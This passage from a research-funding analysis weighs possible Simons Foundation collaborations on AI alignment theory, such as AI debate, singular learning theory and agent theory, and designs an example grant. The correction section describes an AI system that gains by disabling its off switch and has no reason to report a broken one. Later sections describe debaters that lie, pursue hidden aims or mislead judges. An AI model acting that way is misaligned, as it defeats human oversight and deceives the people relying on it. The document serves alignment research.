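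Singular learning theory does reasonably well on most of the criteria. It has new methods, and few people would doubt that predicting how a network will behave from its training data would be a major milestone. A team could set measurable goals, such as predicting in advance when a mid-sized language model will acquire a particular ability. But the foundation could reasonably ask why it should pay for a second collaboration on how networks learn. Murfet also couldn't be the director, because he no longer has a university post. It would be more sensible for a few specialists in the theory who have university posts to join the physics-of-learning team when its first four years end, around 2029.

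### Agents that are part of their world

The standard theory of rational choice treats an agent as something outside the world it acts on, like a chess program that doesn't have to consider that its opponent might unplug it. An AI system that runs companies or writes software is inside its world. It can change the computer it runs on, people can change it, and it can't hold a complete model of a world that includes itself. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, called the resulting puzzles embedded agency.

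In November 2025 Alexander Meulemans and colleagues extended a well-known theory of ideal agents in this direction. Their agents treat themselves as part of the world they are uncertain about, and predict their own actions as well as the events around them. When agents that run similar programs play a game, each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will do, which can lead to cooperation that ordinary theory rules out. The mathematics is interesting, but it describes idealised agents that no computer could run.

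The other half of the problem is correction. Suppose an AI system gets 10 points for finishing a task and none if someone switches it off first. It then gains by disabling the switch. Its designer could offer it points for being switched off, but with 9 points it still resists, and with 11 it tries to get itself switched off. With exactly 10 it scores the same either way, so it has no reason to keep the switch working or to tell anyone if the switch breaks. Nate Soares and colleagues examined schemes of this sort in 2015 and found that none did everything they wanted.

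In July 2025, Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University proposed replacing the single score with five, in strict order of priority, so that deferring to people and keeping their access to the off switch always count for more than the task. He proved that the chance of a violation stays small even if the system learns the five scores imperfectly. He also proved that no general method can decide whether a system that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules. His guarantee holds only if designers can give a system these priorities, which many alignment researchers would consider the hardest part.

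A team could write decent measurable goals for correction, because theorists can state what a safe off switch requires and then prove whether a given design provides it. Embedded agency fails the milestone criterion for now because researchers disagree about what a solution would look like, and a result that one group regards as a breakthrough might strike another as irrelevant. Few tenured professors in the United States or Canada seem to have made either subject their main work, and MPS needs one as director.

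However, these theories probably need the money most of the four, because companies have little reason to pay for theories of idealised agents and few university departments hire people to work on them. The foundation's Simons Symposia would suit a field at this stage. Each is normally a series of three meetings, each a week long, held every second year. Such a series might show whether decision theorists, computer scientists and philosophers can agree on even one question, and would cost far less than $8 million.

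### How the fairness team managed without one definition

A proposal can still win funding if its central concept is contested. The foundation has paid a large team to work on fairness, for example. The dispute behind that collaboration began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program some American courts used to predict whether defendants would be arrested again, overestimated the risk for Black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. Researchers at Cornell and Harvard then proved that, in most circumstances, no such program can satisfy two common definitions of fairness at once. By 2018 one researcher had listed 21 definitions. The Simons Foundation's *New Simons Collaboration Aims to Provide a Mathematical Language for Fairness* (2021) describes its response, a grant of $2 million a year to 13 theoretical computer scientists.

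Omer Reingold, the director, wanted to connect the notions of fairness so that a result about one would help with others. He didn't try to choose the correct definition. He compared the field with cryptography in the 1980s, when many of the basic definitions were still missing, and noted that cryptographers now use many notions of secrecy.

The best-known outcome is the theory of multicalibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 percent of the days for which they forecast a 70 percent chance. A program that predicts arrests can be calibrated overall and still be badly wrong about, say, young women in one city. Multicalibration requires the predictions to be calibrated within each of a very large collection of overlapping groups. Some members had introduced the idea before the grant, but the theory grew a great deal during the grant. It led to "omnipredictors", which people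 can use for many purposes without training a new predictor for each.

Simons Foundation's *2024 Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting* also credits the team with a theory of replicable algorithms, which usually give the same answer when rerun on fresh data, and with methods for checking a complicated data analysis using few resources. Ran Balicer, an Israeli public health expert, told the meeting that the team's work had heavily influenced the rules Israel's largest integrated healthcare organisation uses for introducing AI tools. As an invited speaker, he was unlikely to be critical, but rules in use are stronger evidence than praise.

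Its measures of success were softer. The 2021 article lists the number of papers and the growth of the research community, and the team could have achieved both without learning much about fairness.

The collaboration has also helped alignment theory, apparently by accident. In prover-estimator debate, Bob has to produce probabilities that Alice can't tell from the truth. The proof that he can do this relies on outcome indistinguishability, a concept that Cynthia Dwork, Reingold and others introduced for judging predictions about people. Predictions satisfy it if no test in an agreed collection can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to those predictions. The fairness grant helped pay for that work, but the paper appeared at about the time the grant began and would probably have been written anyway. It is still a good example of tools developed for one contested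 value proving useful for another.

### Are the questions agreed enough?

Many alignment researchers call their field "pre-paradigmatic", a term based on Thomas Kuhn's account of sciences that haven't yet settled on their basic questions. A large grant could make the field settle on them too soon. It would pay for perhaps ten postdocs, attract students, and give one set of definitions the prestige of the Simons name. An MPS team also needs written permission to change its aims, so it would have an incentive to keep working on a poor definition.

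Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon, told the Alignment Project that there are "large amounts of research to be done to make these objectives concrete". The founders of Resolution are more optimistic about theory, but they also think that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". They have decided to pursue many approaches at once because they don't know of any that is likely to succeed alone.

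Some theorists, by contrast, think mathematical guarantees are exactly what the problem needs. Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University, considers them "fundamentally appropriate to circumstances where your solution must be robust to optimization pressure". She presumably means that a capable system searches for ways around any safeguard, so a safeguard that usually works may not last. Shafi Goldwasser of Berkeley, one of the founders of modern cryptography, calls provable guarantees "absolutely fundamental". Both advise the Alignment Project, as Kolter does, and were writing in support of it. Their arguments for the importance of guarantees don't establish that anyone has found the right thing to guarantee.

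The debate papers are better evidence than any of these opinions. An early version of the prover-estimator paper had a mistake in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit three theorists at Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin with finding and fixing the mistake, and the three then became co-authors. Outsiders can find that kind of mistake only if the definitions are precise. Some of the same theorists later designed the better protocol of 2026, so the corrected definition was also good enough to build on.

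Precise definitions can still be the wrong ones. The theory of debate models human judgement as an oracle that always gives the same answer to the same question. If real judges are inconsistent, or if a clever debater can persuade them of something false, the theorems may have little bearing on real oversight. Simons Foundation's *Simons Collaboration on the Theory of Algorithmic Fairness Annual Meeting 2022* similarly warns that "no model or definition can fully capture such complexities" and that partial solutions may legitimise discrimination. The equivalent in alignment would be a company that releases a dangerous system and cites a theorem about debate as evidence that it is safe.

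The fairness team could also compare its definitions with programs that courts, banks and hospitals were already using, so a bad definition would eventually produce results that people could see were unfair. Much of alignment theory lacks this kind of check. Researchers can test debate in a similar way by running debates with existing models and human judges, and singular learning theory can make predictions about existing networks. They have much less evidence for correcting a theory of ideal agents.

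The objection is therefore strong against a "Simons Collaboration on AI Alignment", whose members would have to choose among questions they disagree about. It is much weaker against a collaboration on how a limited judge can check a more powerful computer, because theorists already agree on what counts as an answer and could work on the question even if they thought the rest of alignment theory was confused. A team proposing this narrower question would still need at least one member whose job was to test the assumption about human judges, preferably in the first year.

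The ratings in the table are judgements, and a reviewer could reasonably move several of them by a step.

| Criterion | Debate | ARC's formal explanations | Singular learning theory | Theories of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent opening | Strong: new protocols in 2025 and 2026 | Fair: a new conjecture, but no clear method of proof | Good: early control over what small networks learn | Fair: new theorems about idealised agents |
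| Milestone | Good, if complexity theorists agree | Doubtful: few outsiders have worked on it | Good | Poor: no agreement on what a solution is |
| Measurable goals | Strong | Strong | Good | Fair for correction, poor for embedded agency |
| Need for the money | Fair: other funders are active | Good | Weak: the foundation funds a close neighbour | Strong |
| Leaders who qualify | Strong | Weak: the specialists are at a nonprofit | Weak | Weak |
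| Reason to work together | Strong: proofs and experiments with judges | Fair | Good | Good, but with little common ground yet |
| **Verdict** | **Fits** | **Not alone: a strand of a debate collaboration, or a smaller grant** | **Better as an addition to the physics-of-learning team** | **Not yet: start with a series of meetings** |

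## Designing a collaboration for alignment theory

This section designs an example grant for a team studying debate between AI systems. Nobody has proposed this grant, and the people named below have not agreed to join the team. A funder would give the team up to $8 million over four years, with a possible three-year extension. The design follows the MPS rules except where they would do harm.

### Who already pays for this work

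In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research, with just over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then helped to choose 60 projects, which are spread over eight countries according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The chosen projects made up at most 7.5 percent of all applications and about 59 percent of the shortlist.

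By the awards in February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that this money does not influence which projects win. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000, or $585,000 at $1.30 to the pound. One MPS collaboration therefore costs as much in its first four years as nearly 14 average Alignment Project grants.

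Many of the research questions that UK AISI published for applicants concern debate. The institute said this reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not a judgement that other areas mattered less. Debate was already among the better-supplied parts of alignment theory.

The fund's future is less certain. In February UK AISI promised to open a second round in the summer. By August, according to its *The Alignment Project*, applications were closed and it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to offer other academic grants. Irving and two colleagues from the team that ran the fund had left to help start Resolution, which may have contributed to the change.

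There are few results to judge so far. The clearest is the cryptography paper *How to Avoid Debate*, which the fund supported. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris also won a grant to study how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. Bergemann and colleagues have since written a paper on how to encourage honesty in agents whose preferences and abilities are unknown. Its subject matches the grant, but it isn't clear that the grant paid for it.

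Resolution matters more here than the Alignment Project does. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has awarded it a $160 million grant, of which $108 million is a base sum and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs (*Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The total equals the first terms of 20 MPS collaborations. Debate is one of Resolution's subjects, and Irving is its chief scientist.

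A professor who asks for another $8 million has to explain what Resolution will leave out. By its own account, Resolution does not plan to hire researchers who still need a lot of mentoring, and it worries that recruiting experienced people may leave fewer opportunities for young ones. It would like the field to create more posts like postdoctoral fellowships for people with their own ideas. Universities are good at providing these, and they also have psychologists who know how to run experiments on human judgement.

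### Professors and everyone else

MPS requires PIs to hold tenured or tenure-track posts, or equivalents. This excludes Irving, Murfet and Jacob Pfau, who are all at Resolution. It also excludes Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind and the staff of the Alignment Research Center.

A university could appoint some of these people, but the post would have to count as equivalent to a tenure-track one, and Carleton University says a PI must keep the post for the whole award. Few universities will create a long-term job for one grant, and someone who has just left a university may not want to return. An honorary or visiting title is much easier to arrange, but the foundation may not accept it.

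The director's university could instead pay a nonprofit through a subcontract, if the foundation agreed. This would help a small nonprofit with little money of its own, but not people at companies, which cannot receive the grant.

The cheapest remedy is to let outsiders join as unfunded members and pay for their travel. Irving and Brown-Cohen already have salaries, so they don't need one from the grant, but they would lose the power to hire. Letting an unfunded member supervise a postdoc jointly with a professor could partly make up for that.

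So the rule harms a debate project less than it first appears to, but it does more harm to someone with a good idea who has neither a professorship nor a rich employer. The design therefore sets aside two of its seven postdoc posts as fellowships, whose holders would choose their own problem and host within the team.

There are enough eligible professors for the rest. Yael Tauman Kalai of MIT is an obvious candidate for director. Several advisers to the Alignment Project also have suitable posts. Goldwasser is a full professor. Lincoln is an assistant professor, so she could be a PI but probably not the director, who needs tenure. Marcelo Mattar is an assistant professor of psychology and neural science at New York University, and a department like his could run the experiments with judges.

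### Is seven years too long?

In the previous round, an MPS team waited ten months between its letter of intent and the start of funding, according to UC Santa Cruz's dates. If the current round follows the same schedule, a team that sent its letter in October 2026 will start in September 2027, and most of its new postdocs will arrive a year later. With a renewal, the funding will last until August 2034.

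Irving said in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that he thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will most likely arrive within two to three years. If he is right, a collaboration's postdocs will have only just started when it arrives.

He starts from the fact that AI models are already good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as coding. Companies are spending enormous sums on data for vaguer tasks. Models are also getting better at AI research, including turning poor data into useful training exercises, so each improvement could speed up the next.

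His interviewer, Tom Reed, suggested that progress could be slower. Models might take ten years to become good at tasks such as running a company or an election campaign, because these take a long time and produce little usable data. Irving accepted that this was possible and said he hoped the "10- or 20-year story" was correct. He leads an organisation that raises money partly on the claim that time is short, which is a reason to treat his estimate with some caution, though not to dismiss it.

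On the slow view, a seven-year grant is well timed, because the team would finish in 2034, before the systems it worries about exist or soon after they appear. On the fast view, anything the team learns after its first year or two would probably come too late, and AI systems could do the remaining research themselves. Some people would conclude that a university grant for alignment theory is now pointless.

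That conclusion goes too far, because a funder doesn't know which view is right and can plan for both. It can shorten the wait before work starts, schedule the most useful work first, and decide later whether to pay for the rest.

Other funders have shown that the wait can be shorter. UK AISI planned to decide within ten weeks of its first deadline, 10 September 2025, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. Shortlisted applicants had four of those weeks to improve their plans with a research sponsor. The public announcement came only in February, so the process may have taken longer than planned. Coefficient Giving confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution, though it was dealing with one applicant whose founders were well known.

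In the illustrative design, teams send a short letter by 1 September, hear the decision in mid-November and start on 1 January. They can then advertise at the usual time for postdocs, who arrive the next September, a year after the letter. Under the MPS timetable, the same process takes almost two years.

### When proofs become cheap

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts showed that AI systems can already write mathematics in bulk. The Simons Foundation has a $15 million programme with Anthropic and OpenAI, also from October 2026, so it probably wouldn't object to a team planning to use such tools.

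Resolution expects theory to be easier to automate than experiments. A computer can check a formal proof, so an AI system can tell whether it has succeeded, while an experiment can go wrong in ways that nobody notices. If Resolution is right, an $8 million proposal should not consist mainly of theorems that somebody has already stated. Before sending the letter, the team should spend a week trying to prove its planned theorems with the best AI system it can get, and remove any that the system proves.

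The team would still have to choose the definitions, and two papers on debate from late 2026 suggest that this work is far from finished. One of them, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), considers debaters that are honest and stick to the task but also pursue a hidden aim. These debaters can still reveal information in the transcript that they should have kept private. A theorem that the honest side wins can be correct without preventing such leaks.

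*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising powerful AI should centre on learning. Earlier researchers generally assumed that the correct answers come from some known class of computations, and studied whether a judge could confirm them. With a long enough debate, the judge can in principle confirm the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. The shift to learning seems reasonable because nobody can write down a formula for whether a research plan is good. An AI system has to learn what people mean by "good" from examples, and may learn something else.

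An AI prover that started from the 2018 definitions could have produced hundreds of correct theorems without raising either problem. In alignment, people have a further reason to choose the definitions themselves. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem follows from its definitions even if an untrustworthy system wrote the proof, but it can't confirm that the definitions describe what people want. If an untrustworthy system also chose the definitions, the proof would give people false confidence in the result.

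AI provers will also get better at choosing good definitions, their weak point, since there is no reason a machine couldn't learn to do this. Resolution thinks today's models are clearly worse at it than the best researchers, and it isn't confident automated research will work in time, because mistakes of judgement are hard to catch. For now, a sensible team would spend less on people who prove things and more on people who test whether the definitions fit human judges.

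### How often the judge is wrong

Experiments with people have already changed the theory of debate once. When Irving worked at OpenAI, he hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems. The judge had not seen the problem and didn't know the answer. Barnes found several ways to cheat and changed the rules to stop each one, until she reached one she couldn't stop, the obfuscated arguments problem.

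The next assumption to test is that judges answer simple questions correctly. In the earlier example of Li and colleagues' protocol, a liar lost at least one debate in 64, so 293 debates were enough to catch one. If the judge got 5 percent of the simple questions wrong, at random, an honest debater would lose 5 percent of the debates and a liar about 6.4 percent. By a rough calculation, telling the two apart with a 1 percent chance of error in each direction would then take about 5,900 debates, 20 times as many.

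Overcoming random mistakes therefore takes many debates. Consistent mistakes are worse, because asking the same question 5,900 times won't help if the answer is wrong every time. A debater trained to win will look for claims that people always misjudge. A theory of debate needs a definition of the judge that allows for both kinds of mistake, and writing a good one requires data.

The data are fairly cheap. Measuring an error rate of about 5 percent to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 judgements, which would cost $36,000 if each took half an hour and judges earned $40 an hour. The team would need to repeat the measurement for different kinds of question, and for judges with specialist knowledge, who charge more.

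It would also need human debaters as well as AI ones. Irving says that current models can argue for only a couple of turns before their accuracy drops sharply, whereas people can argue for hours. An experiment that used only today's models might not reveal the tricks that a better debater would find.

### The team and its budget

The team has six PIs. Three, including the director, are complexity theorists or cryptographers. One studies machine learning, and the other two study human judgement and work at a different university from the director's. Up to four researchers from companies and nonprofits join as unfunded members.

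Three of the seven postdocs work on theory, two work on experiments, and two are the fellows, who work on their own problems. Two postdocs whom the PIs already know start in January, and the other five start in September. All seven get three-year contracts at $130,000 a year with benefits. That is $30,000 more than in the earlier standard budget, because Resolution pays well above academic rates.

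| Item | Assumption | Cost over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs | Seven, for three years each | $2,730,000 |
| Research engineer | One, at $180,000 a year | $720,000 |
| Human judges | 7,000 hours at $40, and 2,800 specialist hours at $150 | $700,000 |
| AI models and computing | $120,000 a year | $480,000 |
| Travel | $75,000 a year, including unfunded members | $300,000 |
| Administrator | Half-time, $50,000 a year | $200,000 |
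| Summer salary | Two PIs without tenure, $25,000 a year each | $200,000 |
| Workshop | One a year at $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Director's reduced teaching | One course a year at $30,000 | $120,000 |
| **Reserve** | The director decides | $1,017,000 |
| Indirect costs | 20 percent of everything above | $1,333,000 |
| **Total** | | **$8,000,000** |

The four tenured PIs give up their summer salaries, which saves $400,000. That may put off some good people, and a director who can't persuade them could fund their salaries from the reserve.

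The director can give money from the reserve to any group, including one that joins halfway through, and only has to tell the funder afterwards. However, the funder must approve any money for the director's own group in advance. A director who would never cut a friend's budget may still be willing to refuse the friend extra money.

### A checkpoint after 18 months

The main experiments with judges run in the first 18 months, because everything else depends on them and because on the fast view there may not be time for much more. By then the team should have measured how often judges err when a skilled debater tries to mislead them, and written a definition of the judge that predicts the mistakes people make on new questions.

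Three outsiders then review the work: a theorist, a psychologist and a machine-learning researcher. The funder chooses them, and none should work for an AI company or receive money from the team. They use a list of possible findings that everyone agreed to before the grant began.

| Finding at month 18 | What happens |
|---|---|
| Judges err mostly at random, even against a skilled liar | The work continues as planned |
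| Judges repeat the same mistakes, but better rules or training help | The theorists spend the next year on a new definition of the judge |
| Judges repeat the same mistakes after two changes to the rules | The work on theorems stops, and the team publishes what it found |
| A publicly available AI system can prove the team's remaining theorems | The theory postdocs move to definitions and experiments |
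| Theorists and experimenters have produced nothing together | The funder ends the collaboration and offers the best groups separate grants |

The outsiders would need some discretion, since real findings will rarely match a row exactly. But a list written in advance makes it harder for a team to explain away a bad result. Even a decision to stop would be useful, because an AI company planning to rely on debate would want to know that the theorems assume a kind of judge that doesn't exist.

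If the funder stopped everything at month 18 but honoured the postdocs' contracts, it would save about $3.4 million, assuming the other costs had run evenly. That is well under half of the grant. Dismissing the postdocs would save more, but the next team would then struggle to hire anybody.

Afterwards there should be a shorter check each year, mainly to see whether AI progress has overtaken the plan, as it did with ARIA's Safeguarded AI. If the definitions hold up, a renewal at $2 million a year would pay for three years of tests on AI systems that people use, such as those that review changes to software. On the slow view this may be the most valuable part of the grant, but the funder doesn't have to promise it now.

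### Which MPS rules the design breaks

The reserve breaks the rules most clearly, because it revives the discretionary fund that the Simons Foundation ended. Adding a group halfway through also breaks the rules. MPS has no checkpoint before the fourth-year review, and its timetable is much slower.

The experiments are a borderline case because MPS refuses proposals that are mainly experimental. They take up 47 percent of the budget before the reserve and indirect costs, counting two postdocs, the engineer, the judges and the computing, so the team would have to argue that a theory of judges needs data on judges.

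The design keeps the rule on who can be a PI, the $8 million limit, and the possible three-year renewal. A team applying to the foundation could get fairly close to this design. The director's own award could cover the shared posts and the computing. The team could also invite three outsiders to review its work after 18 months, although their verdict would affect the funding only if the team promised to act on it. The slow start is the one thing a team can do little about, except by using people it already employs.

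### When small grants would be better

The same $8 million would pay for nearly 14 grants of the Alignment Project's average size. If each had an independent 1 in 20 chance of producing something important, at least one would succeed about half the time. A single team would need better than even odds of an equally important result to beat that, and few reviewers would give any team such odds.

This calculation leaves out what the groups learn from each other. With separate small grants, a theorist might prove things about an imaginary judge while a psychologist measures real ones, and they might not read each other's papers. There is a good case for funding debate research as one team, because the theorists and psychologists need each other's results every few months. There isn't yet such a case for theories of ideal agents or for ARC's work on explaining networks. For those, several small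 grants would let people try different definitions without having to agree on one.

Small grants are also better if the main shortage is of people. Sixty projects can bring in 60 groups, many of them new to alignment, and the funder can then see which ones are good. Small grants suit a funder who takes the fast view seriously, because each project can start soon and finish within a year or two.

Even for debate, it may be better to test the riskiest assumption, the one about the judges, before committing the $8 million. A one-year test with a postdoc, an engineer and 3,600 judgements would cost about $460,000, including indirect costs. A funder could make two such grants to rival groups in the autumn and have results by the end of the following year. If both groups found that judges repeat the same mistakes whatever the rules, the funder would know not to fund this team, having spent less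 than $1 million.
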